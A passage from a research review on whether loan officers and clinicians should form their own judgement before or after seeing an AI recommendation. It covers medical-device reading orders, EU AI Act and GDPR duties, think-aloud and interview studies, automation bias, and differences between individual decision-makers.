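The cause is disputed because the study was observational and had no group of doctors who continued without AI over the same period. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The third row of the table gives these explanations some support, since detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before, although AI usually raises it. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors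 to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for their habits to change.

If the decline was real, it would be a reason not to judge AI-first workflows only by the decisions people make while the AI is running. A manual-first workflow might preserve skills by giving people regular practice, but this study did not test that. Loan officers' skills could decline in a similar way without the bank noticing, unless it sometimes asked them to assess old applications without the AI.

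### Medical devices with a set reading order

Some US authorisations for medical software specify the order of human judgement and AI recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a device for a stated use, which can include when the doctor should see its output.

| Device | Task | When the doctor uses its output |
|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker (1998) | Marking suspicious areas on breast scans | After her initial reading |
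| Paige Prostate (2021) | Finding possible cancer in prostate biopsies | After her initial diagnostic review |
| Transpara (2018) | Marking and scoring suspicious areas on breast scans | During her reading |

With Paige Prostate, the pathologist first reviews the digital image of the tissue. If the software finds something suspicious, it then shows her the location most likely to contain cancer. Under the FDA's description of the intended use, she should not treat this output as the primary diagnosis. This resembles a manual-first workflow, but the description does not require her to record a provisional judgement before she sees the location.

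The FDA cleared Transpara, the software used in MASAI, for use while the doctor reads the scan, so US rules allow different orders even for the same task. The order depends on the use that the manufacturer proposes and supports with evidence, and the FDA has not declared one order best for all devices. Doctors may depart from the stated use in practice.

### What EU law requires

No EU rule on credit decisions specifies whether people should form their own judgement before or after seeing an AI recommendation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes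 as a tendency to rely too much on that output.

To reduce that bias, a bank could ask officers for a provisional judgement, or it could rely on training or warnings. Awareness alone may be a weak safeguard, since radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment misused the AI's predictions even when they knew its accuracy. The Act comes closest to prescribing a procedure in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the rule does not require them to examine the images before seeing the match.

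These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date covers credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act may not apply to some of the German traffic-light systems, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

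Data protection law applies whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision subject to Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

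Züger and colleagues take the ruling to mean that a decision is still automated if a person simply accepts the recommendation. The court considered how much the score influenced the decision, not when the lender saw it. An AI-first officer who examines the case properly could therefore satisfy the law, while a manual-first officer who always defers to the score might not. But a manual-first log would give a bank better evidence that its officers exercise their own judgement.

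The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated means to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the directive gives the consumer the right to ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person reconsider the decision. The human review happens after the system has decided, and the directive does not require the lender to hide the system's result from the reviewer while they read the file.

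## Think-aloud and interview studies

A bank's log can record that an officer approved a loan against the AI's recommendation, but not when she looked at the recommendation or what she thought of it. Researchers can learn more by having people think aloud while they decide, or by interviewing them afterwards. These studies are small, and few can measure the effect of order. They are useful mainly for finding out which order professionals use when nobody imposes one, and what reasons they give for following or rejecting the AI's recommendation.

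### What people can and can't report

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, and that doing so may slow them down but should not change what they think next. Asking people to explain their thoughts can change their thinking, because they may look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered.

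The instructions therefore matter. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to talk continuously while labelling interview transcripts by topic, without interpreting or explaining what they were doing. Nobody interrupted them with prompts. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) gave looser instructions to physicians deciding how to treat sepsis. The researcher asked them to talk through how they interpreted the information and arrived at a recommendation, as if to someone shadowing them. These looser instructions probably produce a clearer account, but the account is closer to an explanation, so giving it is more likely to alter the decision.

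Thinking aloud may itself affect which explanations people prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI's recommendation came with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or pictures of four similar meals. In an online experiment, 63% of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient list. But when 11 others did the task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals.

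The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made people think harder about the explanations, which would make it a kind of cognitive forcing function. The difference could also come from the participants, since the 11 who thought aloud were mostly graduate students and the others were crowdworkers. If the researchers are right, a think-aloud study of loan officers would probably underestimate how readily they accept the AI's recommendation in their ordinary work.

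Asking people to recall a decision afterwards doesn't interfere with the decision, but they may have forgotten some steps and may fill the gaps with a plausible story. The written comments in *The Value of Man in AI Man* are retrospective accounts of this kind, from officers who also had to justify their decisions.

Interviews can cover months of experience instead of a single case. Most are semi-structured, which *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) describes as starting from a prepared list of questions and adding follow-ups. One of its questions is why people think their current interactions with AI are designed as they are. Interviews can also reveal things that logs don't record, such as the staff shortages and fear of punishment that German lenders described to Züger and colleagues.

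However, people can only report what they noticed. An officer whose own estimate rose because she glanced at the AI's 60% may sincerely say that she ignored it. Interviews are therefore better evidence of how people think they use AI than of how much it influences them.

### What a transcript adds to the log

Suppose the bank displays the AI's 60% beside the baker's file and asks the officer to think aloud. A researcher then divides the recording into short passages and gives each one a code. An invented example might look like this:

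| Time | What the officer says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | "Turnover's steady. The plan looks sensible." | Reads the file |
| 1:10 | "I'd put him at about 30%." | Forms her own view |
| 1:25 | "The system has 60. That's high." | Consults the AI and notices a disagreement |
| 1:50 | "Maybe it's the credit history. Yes, that's quite short." | Looks for the reason in the file |
| 2:30 | "Call it 40, then. I'd still approve." | Revises her estimate and overrides the AI |

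Unlike the log, the transcript shows that she judged the case first even though the screen allowed her to start with the AI. It also shows that she moved from 30% to 40% after the disagreement led her to return to the credit history. But the AI may have influenced her 30%, because she could have seen the score without mentioning it.

Researchers who sort many decisions by order need a rule, such as counting a case as manual-first if the officer states a view before she mentions the AI. They also need codes that separate similar steps. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) uses one code for noticing a possible problem with the AI's work and another for confirming or ruling out an error. An officer who remarks that 60% looks high but never checks why would get only the first code.

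Coding think-aloud recordings depends on the coder's judgement. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded 26 people thinking aloud. Two of the researchers developed a shared set of codes from four participants' recordings, then divided the other 22 between them. They coded each decision without knowing whether it was correct, so the outcome could not influence how they coded the reasoning. But only one researcher coded each of those 22 recordings, so it is hard to tell whether someone else would have coded them the same way.

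### The order professionals choose

A search of the literature found no think-aloud study that sorts credit professionals into AI-first, manual-first and mixed patterns. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Towards Responsible AI*. They held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at a bank based in Italy and used the results to design an interface for investigating whether a lending model was fair. They then tested it with loan officers and data scientists in a think-aloud study. Because the interface was not for deciding on applications, the study can't show when an officer would look at a recommendation.

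Evidence from other professions suggests that experienced people often prefer to judge first. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, who take images of patients' skin and pick out suspicious spots. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had experience with AI tools for this work.

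Many participants described making their own decision and then opening the AI to confirm it, even when they already felt confident. One melanographer called the AI "a reassuring little friend in clinic". Others consulted it only when they were still unsure after their own examination, much as they would ask a colleague, so they used it in only some cases.

The clinicians mainly associated looking at the AI first with beginners. Three experienced melanographers had noticed new colleagues using it as a guide, and another said she had relied on it most when she started.

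Participants who judged first wanted to keep the AI from influencing their assessment. One dermatologist warned that if you click the AI button first, "you won't actually get a real idea what you're thinking". A general practitioner described a research project whose clinicians deliberately examined every patient before running the AI. Several participants feared that they or their colleagues would lose skills, or never develop them. They also pointed out that the AI assesses an image, whereas they can ask how long a spot has been there and feel whether it is rough or raised.

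An AI that clinicians use for reassurance can improve a decision only if it sometimes disagrees with them and they act on the disagreement. One dermatologist would remove a worrying spot even if the AI judged it benign, so the AI could not prevent that clinician from operating unnecessarily. Others hoped that a second opinion would spare patients such operations. The interviews can't show which happens more often, because nobody observed these clinicians at work. Fogliato and colleagues did observe veterinary radiologists who judged first, and these radiologists rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI's output.

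Policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study could not choose whether to judge a document before seeing GPT-4's labels. For some documents, they were shown the labels GPT-4 had already assigned to each paragraph and could keep or correct them. They worked at 225 words per minute on these documents, compared with 96 on documents they labelled alone. On average, experts working alone chose 44% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned to the same document, while those who saw its labels kept 71%.

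The researchers see this as anchoring. But some of the extra agreement may reflect good suggestions that the experts would have missed, or differences between the experts, because different experts labelled each document in the two conditions. With only four experts and four documents, the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result fits the melanoma clinicians' belief that seeing the AI's answer first would influence them.

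### Crime analysts who check the AI's suggestions

In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) could compare what professionals reported with what they did. They observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency who look for serious sexual offences committed by the same person. Traditionally, an analyst studies one offence, lists the behaviour the offender might repeat, and searches a database for similar cases.

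The AI tool listed the 20 offences most likely to be linked to the one under investigation. It gave each a probability and highlighted the factors behind it, such as how close together the crimes were. Analysts could also open a table comparing the offenders' behaviour. This table did not depend on the AI's predictions and resembled the ones analysts normally made by hand. Four analysts each worked through three real crime series and two each worked through two, making 16 sessions in all.

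Eye-tracking showed that analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they used to find details of each offence in other databases. They looked next most often at two of the AI's factors, the geographical distance between the crimes and the similarity of the offender's methods. Partway down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but continued to examine those two factors. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened the behaviour table at least ten times, nearly always to compare one offence with the original. Participants also pointed out that a chart in the tool displayed incorrect data.

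The analysts did more than accept the AI's ranking, but they varied in how much they checked. One opened the behaviour table once in each of the last two sessions, for less than 20 seconds each time. Another had it open for more than two hours in a single session. An analyst could have left the table open without reading it, and the eye-tracker did not record what analysts looked at on other screens.

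In this workflow, the AI suggests which cases to examine and the analyst then judges each one. Her checks can catch a false link but can't recover a real one that the AI ranked too low for her to see. The study could not measure such omissions, because the researchers chose series with at least one linked offence in the top 20. It also examined how analysts worked, not how often they reached the right conclusion. A bank could miss bad loans in the same way if its officers investigated only the applications that the AI flagged as risky.

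Radiologists don't always investigate when the AI disagrees with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a US hospital that used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the results in their final judgements, after working out how the AI's findings related to their own. Asking people to make a judgement before they see the AI's result may therefore add little if they have no practical way to investigate a disagreement.

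### Reasons for following or rejecting the AI

Chen and colleagues recorded 26 participants' reasons as they made decisions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Most had experience with machine learning, so they may have been better than loan officers at spotting an AI's weaknesses.

Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again while thinking aloud, with the AI's answer and an explanation on the screen. The AI was right on 10 of the 16. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much weight the AI gave to each factor or word. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

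Some people deliberately formed their own view before looking at the AI's answer, although the case and the answer were on the screen together. The type of explanation affected how easy this was. For the biographies, the factor weights appeared as coloured highlights over the text, and one participant complained that these made them "think less". Explanations that showed similar cases were easier to leave until later. Buçinca and colleagues also saw a participant who often judged the meal first when the explanation showed similar meals. A bank could therefore keep the AI's output away from the part of the screen where officers read the file, which would encourage them to judge first without requiring it.

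People overrode the AI when they had a strong view that conflicted with its answer. One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored a prediction to the contrary. People with a weak view studied the AI's explanation more closely, and if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to follow the AI. When a strong view matched the AI's answer, people decided quickly, sometimes without reading the explanation.

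They also used what they knew about particular factors. One person agreed that age affects income but was surprised by how much weight the AI gave it. Others inferred things the AI had not considered, such as a person's career stage from their age, education and occupation. Similarly, a loan officer might object if the AI marked the baker down for his short credit history without considering his steady turnover.

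Participants also had doubts about the AI itself. They worried that it was biased if it gave a lot of weight to gender, that it could not take context into account, or that it would handle unusual cases badly. With the second type of explanation, they could also see whether the AI had been wrong about similar people.

The table combines the two tasks, using the published counts.

| | Factor weights | Similar cases |
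|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62.5% | 71% |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

People working alone were right about 61% of the time and the AI 62.5%, so only the similar cases led to better decisions than either made alone. Much of the benefit came from the clear warning people got when the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. They then kept a right first answer 13 times out of 15, compared with 11 out of 23 otherwise. The warning was unusually reliable because the AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its current answer was right.

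These numbers are exploratory. The first answers came from an earlier round, and people often did not recognise the cases when they saw them again, so some changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

The transcripts also show that people who state a doubt about the AI's answer don't always override it. In 18 cases, participants who saw factor weights switched from their own correct answer to a wrong one. In eight of these, they said their own view was weak, and in six they found the explanation convincing. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but accepted the AI's answer anyway. Overrides can also be wrong even when the reason for them sounds good. Most participants who rejected a correct answer also said it conflicted with their own view.

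### When trust and performance diverge

In the online experiment on meals, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and they were more likely to call the ingredient list the more helpful explanation. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with the similar meals. When it was right, accuracy was about the same with either explanation. A bank that chose a display by asking officers which one they trusted could end up with the one that made errors harder to catch.

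People can misjudge their own ability to spot errors. Many participants who thought aloud said that the AI's mistakes were easier to see when the explanation showed similar meals. Yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw that explanation.

Interviews are more useful for finding out what people need in order to check an AI. After taking part in experiments, the fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) asked for explanations they could easily verify against other data or their team's usual practice. They also said managers often tell them what their current goal should be, which an experiment with fixed instructions can miss. But people who ask for explanations may not use them. Participants acting as loan officers in Chan's experiment avoided explanations when their bonuses depended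 on repayment.

### Which reasons have experimental support

The table groups the main reasons that people gave, and compares them with the experiments described earlier.

| Stated reason | Who gave it | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI because my own view is weak | Intuition study | Partial. Credit specialists gained most from a simple AI message when they were unsure. |
| Follow it because the explanation makes sense | Intuition study | Yes. In He and colleagues' loan task, explanations made people switch more often, even to wrong answers. |
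| Reject it because I have a strong view | Intuition study, melanoma clinicians | Partial. AI output did not help credit specialists with a firm negative view. |
| Reject it because its reasons look wrong | Intuition study | Yes. Disclosing the AI's reasons affected overrides in lending experiments by Lu and Chan. |
| Reject it because it lacks context | Intuition study, melanoma clinicians | Partial. Lenders with more discretion improved credit risk only for very opaque borrowers. |
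| Reject it because it was wrong on similar cases | Intuition study | Exploratory results from the same study only. |
| Ignore it because it flags too much | Melanoma clinicians | None of these experiments tested this. |
| Judge first to avoid its influence | Melanoma clinicians | Yes. Clinicians followed flags more when they saw them from the start. |
| Judge first to keep my skills | Melanoma clinicians | None. The Polish colonoscopy study was observational. |

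For a loan officer who has visited the business, the most important of these reasons is that the AI lacks context. The trade-credit experiment only partly supports this reason, because it doesn't show that lenders can tell when their own knowledge is more useful than the model's.

The melanoma clinicians seem to be right that seeing the AI's answer first would influence them, but if the AI is accurate, that influence could improve their decisions.

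## Differences between individual decision-makers

The melanoma clinicians associated looking at the AI first with beginners, so a bank might consider giving new loan officers one workflow and experienced officers another. It would need a characteristic that it can measure in advance and that predicts which order suits an officer better. Most studies instead examine who follows an AI or who gains from having one. An officer might gain equally from AI in either order, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about which order to choose.

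### Unaided skill and regression to the mean

Weaker performers might gain more from AI because they make more mistakes for it to correct. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, with 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They measured how far each radiologist's probability estimates were from the reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, with and without AI. The effect of AI on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase.

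Regression to the mean made weaker radiologists seem to gain more when the researchers used the same patients to measure skill and improvement. People who score unusually well or badly, partly by luck, tend to score closer to the average next time. In this analysis, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra improvement.

Suppose two loan officers are each right on 70% of applications in the long run. On a test of 20 applications, one could easily get 12 right and the other 16 by chance. The bank labels them weak and strong, then gives both an AI that has no effect on their decisions. Each can expect to get 14 of the next 20 right, so the "weak" officer appears to improve by two and the "strong" one to get worse by two.

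Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Skill then no longer significantly predicted improvement overall, or for any of the 15 diagnostic tasks after correction for multiple tests. The confirmation tree's results by skill level did not separate the two measurements in this way.

Dreyfuss and Hoong sorted loan specialists by their accuracy on ten practice applications, separate from the main task. The less accurate half gained slightly more from the simple AI messages. Using separate applications removes the artefact that comes from measuring skill and improvement on the same decisions, but ten decisions are such a rough measure of skill that the experiment could have missed a stronger relationship.

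### Years of experience

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides some of the clearest evidence that experience matters. The experiment had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

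| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong AI suggestions, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so the size of the effect may differ with a real system.

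*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern from nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers judged it normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. There were apparently only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusual reader could account for much of the difference.

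Both results concern over-reliance, but someone who resists wrong recommendations may also resist right ones. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In most conditions, they saw a GPT-4 model's answer alongside the case, and that answer was right 80% of the time. In the table below, the figures with AI are averages across four versions of the display, and the last row is calculated from the others.

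| | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on cases the AI got wrong, without seeing its answer | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong on cases the AI got wrong, after seeing its answer | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Wrong on cases the AI got right, after seeing its answer | 18% | 11% |

The tutors followed the AI less than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was usually right, so by following it less they gained only 2 points from it, compared with about 4 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), so the experiment is weak evidence that expertise reduces the benefit of AI. Also, without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the others, and their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the others. Training, age and recruitment could each explain why the tutors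 followed the AI less.

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, loan specialists with fewer years in the job were 8 points less accurate without AI than their more experienced colleagues, and using AI closed about half of that gap. The AI had all the information the specialists had, so following it more could only help on average. In practice, an experienced officer who knows the borrower may have good reason to follow an AI's recommendation less.

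Yu and colleagues found no such pattern. They tried to predict each radiologist's improvement from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists they expected to improve more gained 0.07 points, and the rest gained 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a modest difference could still exist. Experience might also reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance by amounts that roughly cancel out.

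Two meta-analyses do little to settle whether experience affects how much clinicians benefit from AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians did worse than senior ones when both used AI, after adjusting for scan type. This compares their final performance, not how much AI improved it. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

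### Confidence in the provisional judgement

People who are confident in their initial judgement seem less willing to change it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 master's students to choose the missing panel in a series of visual patterns. The students gave an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 36% of the time when it was 5. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence.

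The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, with about eight disagreements per student. It also mixes differences in confidence between students, some of whom may be more confident than others on every puzzle, with differences in how sure each student is from one answer to the next. Only the differences between students would help a bank to assign workflows by person.

Resistance to the AI does not show good judgement either. The students' confidence averaged 3.66, although only 37% of their first answers were right. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, so a student who never switched would have rejected slightly more right AI answers than wrong ones.

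A bank cannot use an officer's confidence about an application to choose between AI-first and manual-first for that application, because she has already made a provisional judgement by the time she can say how sure she is. Her confidence could only help the bank decide what to do next, such as whether to show her the AI recommendation or ask a colleague.

A bank could instead measure in advance how well an officer's confidence matches her accuracy. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) did this with 128 people who each made 20 income predictions. Cau and Spano classified 91% as overconfident and fewer than 1% as underconfident, so a workflow chosen on this basis would be the same for nearly everyone.

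In their second study, 159 people worked without AI, with a manual-first workflow, or with AI assistance tailored to their confidence. Both kinds of assistance improved accuracy over no AI, but only the manual-first workflow also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers think people made these gains by copying the AI's answers and confidence levels, with little critical assessment of its advice.

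### Need for cognition

Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, is an obvious trait to consider when choosing an order, because a manual-first workflow requires more effort. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, review earlier experiments and note that high and low scorers differed mainly when people had to answer first or ask for the AI's help. In the cognitive forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, high scorers generally performed better, even though they liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary displays.

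If this pattern were reliable, a manual-first workflow might help some officers much more than others. But when 288 people each assessed eight loan applications, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between high and low scorers. Both groups gave the most importance to the loan details, then to the explanations, and the least to the AI's prediction and its stated confidence and accuracy. The experiment compared types of explanation, not the order of human judgement and AI recommendation. Eight decisions also give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, which makes any real link between accuracy and a trait harder to detect.

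*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports only marginal correlations between over-reliance and personality traits, including need for cognition. In *Beyond Awareness*, people with a high need for cognition thought more highly of their own abilities but were no more accurate.

That study had more encouraging results for actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view. People who scored high on it were more accurate and rejected good advice less often. A bank might value this trait in any officer, but the result does not show whether such an officer would do better judging a case before or after seeing the AI's recommendation.

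### Attitudes to algorithms and familiarity with AI

People's opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. *Adjust for Trust* reports that earlier studies also found that a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance, and instead examines the trust people report after each case. This trust can change during a session, so a bank could not use it to sort officers into fixed groups.

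Dreyfuss and Hoong measured how much their loan specialists tended to neglect algorithmic information. The introduction to their paper says that specialists who neglected it made less effective use of the AI, but the results section says that they gained more from it.

The results differed more clearly by how much inside knowledge specialists thought they had. Those who thought they had little gained 7.4 points from the message with the 50% cut-off, while the rest gained 4.2. The first group was right, since nobody in the experiment knew anything that the AI lacked.

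Familiarity with AI may affect whether people want to use it. When the specialists could choose, 35 of the 149 preferred to work without AI. Of these, 40% had never used any AI, compared with 17% and 22% in the two groups that chose different kinds of AI output. But previous experience with AI tools did not predict which of Yu and colleagues' radiologists benefited from AI.

### Telling stable differences from noise

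Chance can look like a personal difference when each person judges only a few cases. Suppose one of Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists judges ten applications in each of the five conditions and has a 70% chance of being right on every application. Her score in her best condition will still average about 86% by chance. If a bank then gave her that condition permanently, she would still be right only 70% of the time.

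Statisticians correct for this by pulling each person's result towards the group average:

estimate = group average + s × (own average − group average)

s = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of one decision / number of decisions)

Suppose officers' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between officers is then 0.05², or 0.0025, and the variance of one decision is about 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If an officer gets 9 of 10 applications right, the weight on her own record, s, is 0.11, and the best estimate of her accuracy is 72%. If she gets 180 of 200 right, s is 0.70 and the estimate is 84%.

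Yu and colleagues applied a correction of this kind and still found differences between radiologists. The half who benefited more from AI improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. The tiny p-value means little, because sorting people by their improvement guarantees a gap between the groups. The size of the gap after the correction is better evidence of real differences, though the researchers could not predict them.

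*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* also reports that a person's over-reliance rate stayed stable throughout the experiment. An officer's past decisions may therefore predict over-reliance better than a personality questionnaire. But this was one experiment on one task, and the rate might not stay stable over months of work at a bank.

Comparing many subgroups can also produce differences by chance. Dreyfuss and Hoong looked at ten characteristics, including gender. The message with the 50% cut-off raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well without AI. By a rough calculation, the difference between these gains is about twice its standard error, and one difference of that size among ten comparisons could well be due to chance.

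A bank would need far more data than these experiments collected to choose an order for each officer from her own record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in her accuracy between AI-first and manual-first, it would need about 1,300 of her decisions in each order, all with known outcomes. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, specialists saw the AI signal before the application only about four times each.

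### Personalised signals for loan officers

A Bayesian hierarchical model can make better use of limited records by combining each individual's data with the group's. An officer with few decisions gets an estimate close to that for similar officers, and her own record counts for more as it grows. Dreyfuss and Hoong used such a model to set the AI's cut-off for each specialist, but did not change the order of human judgement and AI recommendation.

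In their model, a specialist approves a loan if this sum is above zero:

inclination to approve + own view of the applicant + weight on the AI × AI signal + random variation

The model estimates each specialist's inclination to approve and the weight she gives to the AI, separately for each type of signal. The researchers then simulated her decisions on 1,000 new applications and chose the cut-off with the highest predicted accuracy. For 55% of specialists this was still 50%, while 30% would switch to a cut-off of 70% and 15% to one of 30%. The model predicted that these changes would raise average accuracy by 2.5 points compared with giving everyone the 50% cut-off. No specialist had yet worked with a personalised cut-off, so this gain is untested and depends on the model describing their decisions correctly.

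Hoong and Dreyfuss planned a two-stage trial with 200 to 300 loan specialists to test personal cut-offs. In the first stage, every specialist works under five conditions, which provides data for choosing each person's cut-off. In the second, half the specialists receive their personal cut-off, a quarter receive the common 50% cut-off, and a quarter receive one of the policies that did best on average in the first stage.

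The researchers added this last group in a revision to the planned trial (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). This makes the test stronger. Without the group, personalised cut-offs could appear to work only because they moved many people to a cut-off that would have been better for everyone.

The same revision allows the researchers to exclude people based on their first-stage performance. This won't necessarily bias the comparison if they apply the same rule to every group, but the results might not apply to the kind of officer they exclude. The second stage was due to end in June 2025, and the registration includes no results, so whether personalised signals work better than a common one is still unknown.

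### Assigning the order by person or by case

The evidence does not support choosing a different workflow for each person. None of these characteristics reliably predicts which order suits someone, and even a dependable measure of over-reliance would not be enough, because the better order also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a new officer follows almost any recommendation she sees before forming her own judgement. Showing her the recommendation first would probably make her decisions worse if the AI is weak and better if it is much more accurate than she is, so a software update could change which order the bank should use for her.

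The evidence offers more support for varying the workflow by case. Yu and colleagues found that the AI's error on a particular patient strongly influenced whether the AI helped the radiologist. A bank can't observe that error in advance, but the AI's confidence may partly indicate it.

Cohen and colleagues tested a rule for choosing between a person's answer and the AI's, using answers from 20 students who had seen the AI's probability for every option in a visual puzzle. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's. It gave the right answer on 69.5% of puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the students and 60% for the AI. The rule accepted more of the AI's right answers than the students had (95% against 76%) but corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors (31% against 38%). The researchers applied the rule to existing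 answers, so it still needs to be tested with new participants.

This rule, like the best policy in the fact-checking experiment, determines whose answer to use, not which assessment comes first. The German breast-screening software varies the order by case, but its evaluation compared screening with and without AI, so it can't show whether varying the order helped.

A bank could test the earlier suggestion of asking for provisional judgements only on businesses that leave few records. It would need to randomise the order of judgement and recommendation both among those businesses and among well-documented borrowers, then compare the results.
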